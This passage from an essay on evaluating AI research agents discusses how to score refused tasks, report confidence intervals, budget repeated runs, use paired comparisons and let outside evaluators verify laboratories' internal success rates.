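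Each rule suits a different reader. The published score shows roughly what people would get from a service that switches models automatically. A researcher with access only to Fable 5.1 would get nothing on the refused tasks, so for that reader those tasks should score zero. The third rule comes closest to measuring the model's skill on work it accepts. Wu and colleagues make this comparison possible by stating their rule and publishing the refusal rates, but they don't report how many of Fable 5.1's 12 full reproductions Opus 5 produced.

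### One result, rewritten

Lin and colleagues give GPT-6.1-Sol's strict success rate on ARE-bench as 66.22 ± 5.39. A reader who has to decide whether to use the agent would need something more like this:

> GPT-6.1-Sol, running in Codex, met every requirement in 149 of 225 runs (66.2%). It ran three times on each of 75 medium- or high-difficulty requests from researchers' own projects. The 95% confidence interval for other requests chosen in the same way is about 55% to 76%. A language model, GLM-5.3, graded the work. If an agent ran out of time, GLM-5.3 graded the files it had delivered by then. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, scored 56.9%. We cannot tell from the overall scores alone whether the 9.3-point difference is more than chance, or whether it comes from the model or the scaffold.

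The Wilson interval is calculated as if the agent had attempted each of the 75 tasks once. It is slightly too wide, because three runs provide more information than one. A better calculation would need the outcomes for each task, and with the variances from earlier examples it would narrow the interval by only about a percentage point on each side.

### "Repeated runs cost too much"

Whether evaluators can afford to run every task several times depends on the benchmark, though they often object that they can't. Lin and colleagues estimate the model charges for one run of one ARE-bench task at about $2.17 for GPT-6.1-Sol, $5.69 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.20 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Another pass through all 75 tasks would cost about $163, $427 and $15, respectively. These figures exclude computers and grading, but they are small compared with the work of building the benchmark.

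RECLAIM is more expensive because its agents train models. Its 396 runs cost $4,835, and 78% of that was GPU time. Two more runs per paper would add about $9,700. Salunkhe and colleagues had already left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so they would have had to cut something else to pay for the extra runs.

Repeating only some of the runs would still be quite informative. If each of the four agents repeated 25 randomly chosen papers once, the 100 extra runs would cost about $1,200. The share of repeats that ended differently from the first run would show how inconsistent the agents are on average. If the true share were 20%, the estimate would have a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish fairly steady agents from erratic ones.

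The objection is strongest for PaperBenchX. An attempt took 5.55 hours on average, so the 930 attempts took more than 5,000 hours, not counting the clean replays. A second round would double that. Four other measures would take little or no extra time.

The outcome of every task is the most valuable thing a report can include. Anyone who later tests a new agent on the same tasks, with the same set-up and grader, can then make a paired comparison without rerunning the old agents. Several teams can also contribute one run each and pool the runs to measure how much the results vary.

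Evaluators can also state the smallest difference their design can detect. On PaperBenchX, McNemar's test can detect only a lead of at least six full reproductions, and stating this next to the leaderboard would keep readers from overinterpreting a lead of one. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the paired interval between Opus 5.5 and Astra implies a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the true gap would have to be about 8 points for the benchmark to detect it 80% of the time. Vrdoljak and colleagues warn readers about differences below 5 points, but that threshold is a little too low for this pair.

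Paired designs give more precise comparisons from the same number of runs. If the analysis ignored that Opus 5.5 and Astra attempted the same tasks, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 7.2 points. Pairing their results by task reduces it to about 5.5 points. An unpaired benchmark would have needed about 70% more tasks to match that.

An evaluator who can't afford to repeat runs can say so in the report and draw a more modest conclusion, which is still useful. For example, PaperBenchX's single runs are enough to show that no agent came close to reproducing most of the papers, but not to rank the leading agents.

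### Results that no outsider can rerun

Some figures come from a laboratory's own work, and the most detailed are OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without help. Such figures are useful because they come from tasks that researchers needed done and that no benchmark designer simplified, and because they cover proprietary systems that no public benchmark includes.

But outsiders cannot run most of the checks described above on a company's internal tasks. CORE-Bench's grading errors were found after an outside researcher tried a different scaffold. Without that kind of outside testing, a grader that is too strict or too lenient may go unnoticed for longer. Percentages from two laboratories are also not comparable, because the laboratories use different tasks, definitions of success and graders.

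A company could recover some of this without publishing its code. It could report how many tasks each percentage is based on, how many tasks it excluded because their outcome was unclear, and how often its automatic classifier disagreed with a person on a random sample. It could also run every new model on a fixed set of past tasks, to distinguish improvements in the agents from changes in the work.

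PaperBenchX and ExpertCrowd-SWE also suggest releasing a sample of tasks and keeping the rest private. The sample is most informative if the developers choose it at random and publish scores for both parts. Wu and colleagues instead released one representative task from each of their 12 research areas. These tasks show outsiders how the grading works in each field, but agents' scores on them could differ considerably from those on the other 81.

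Outside evaluators could rerun internal tasks on a company's premises. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and discusses how to make the results useful. To verify a company's success rates on research code, evaluators would need permission to draw their own random sample of tasks, rerun the agents, check the grader by hand, and publish their counts even when they differ from the company's.
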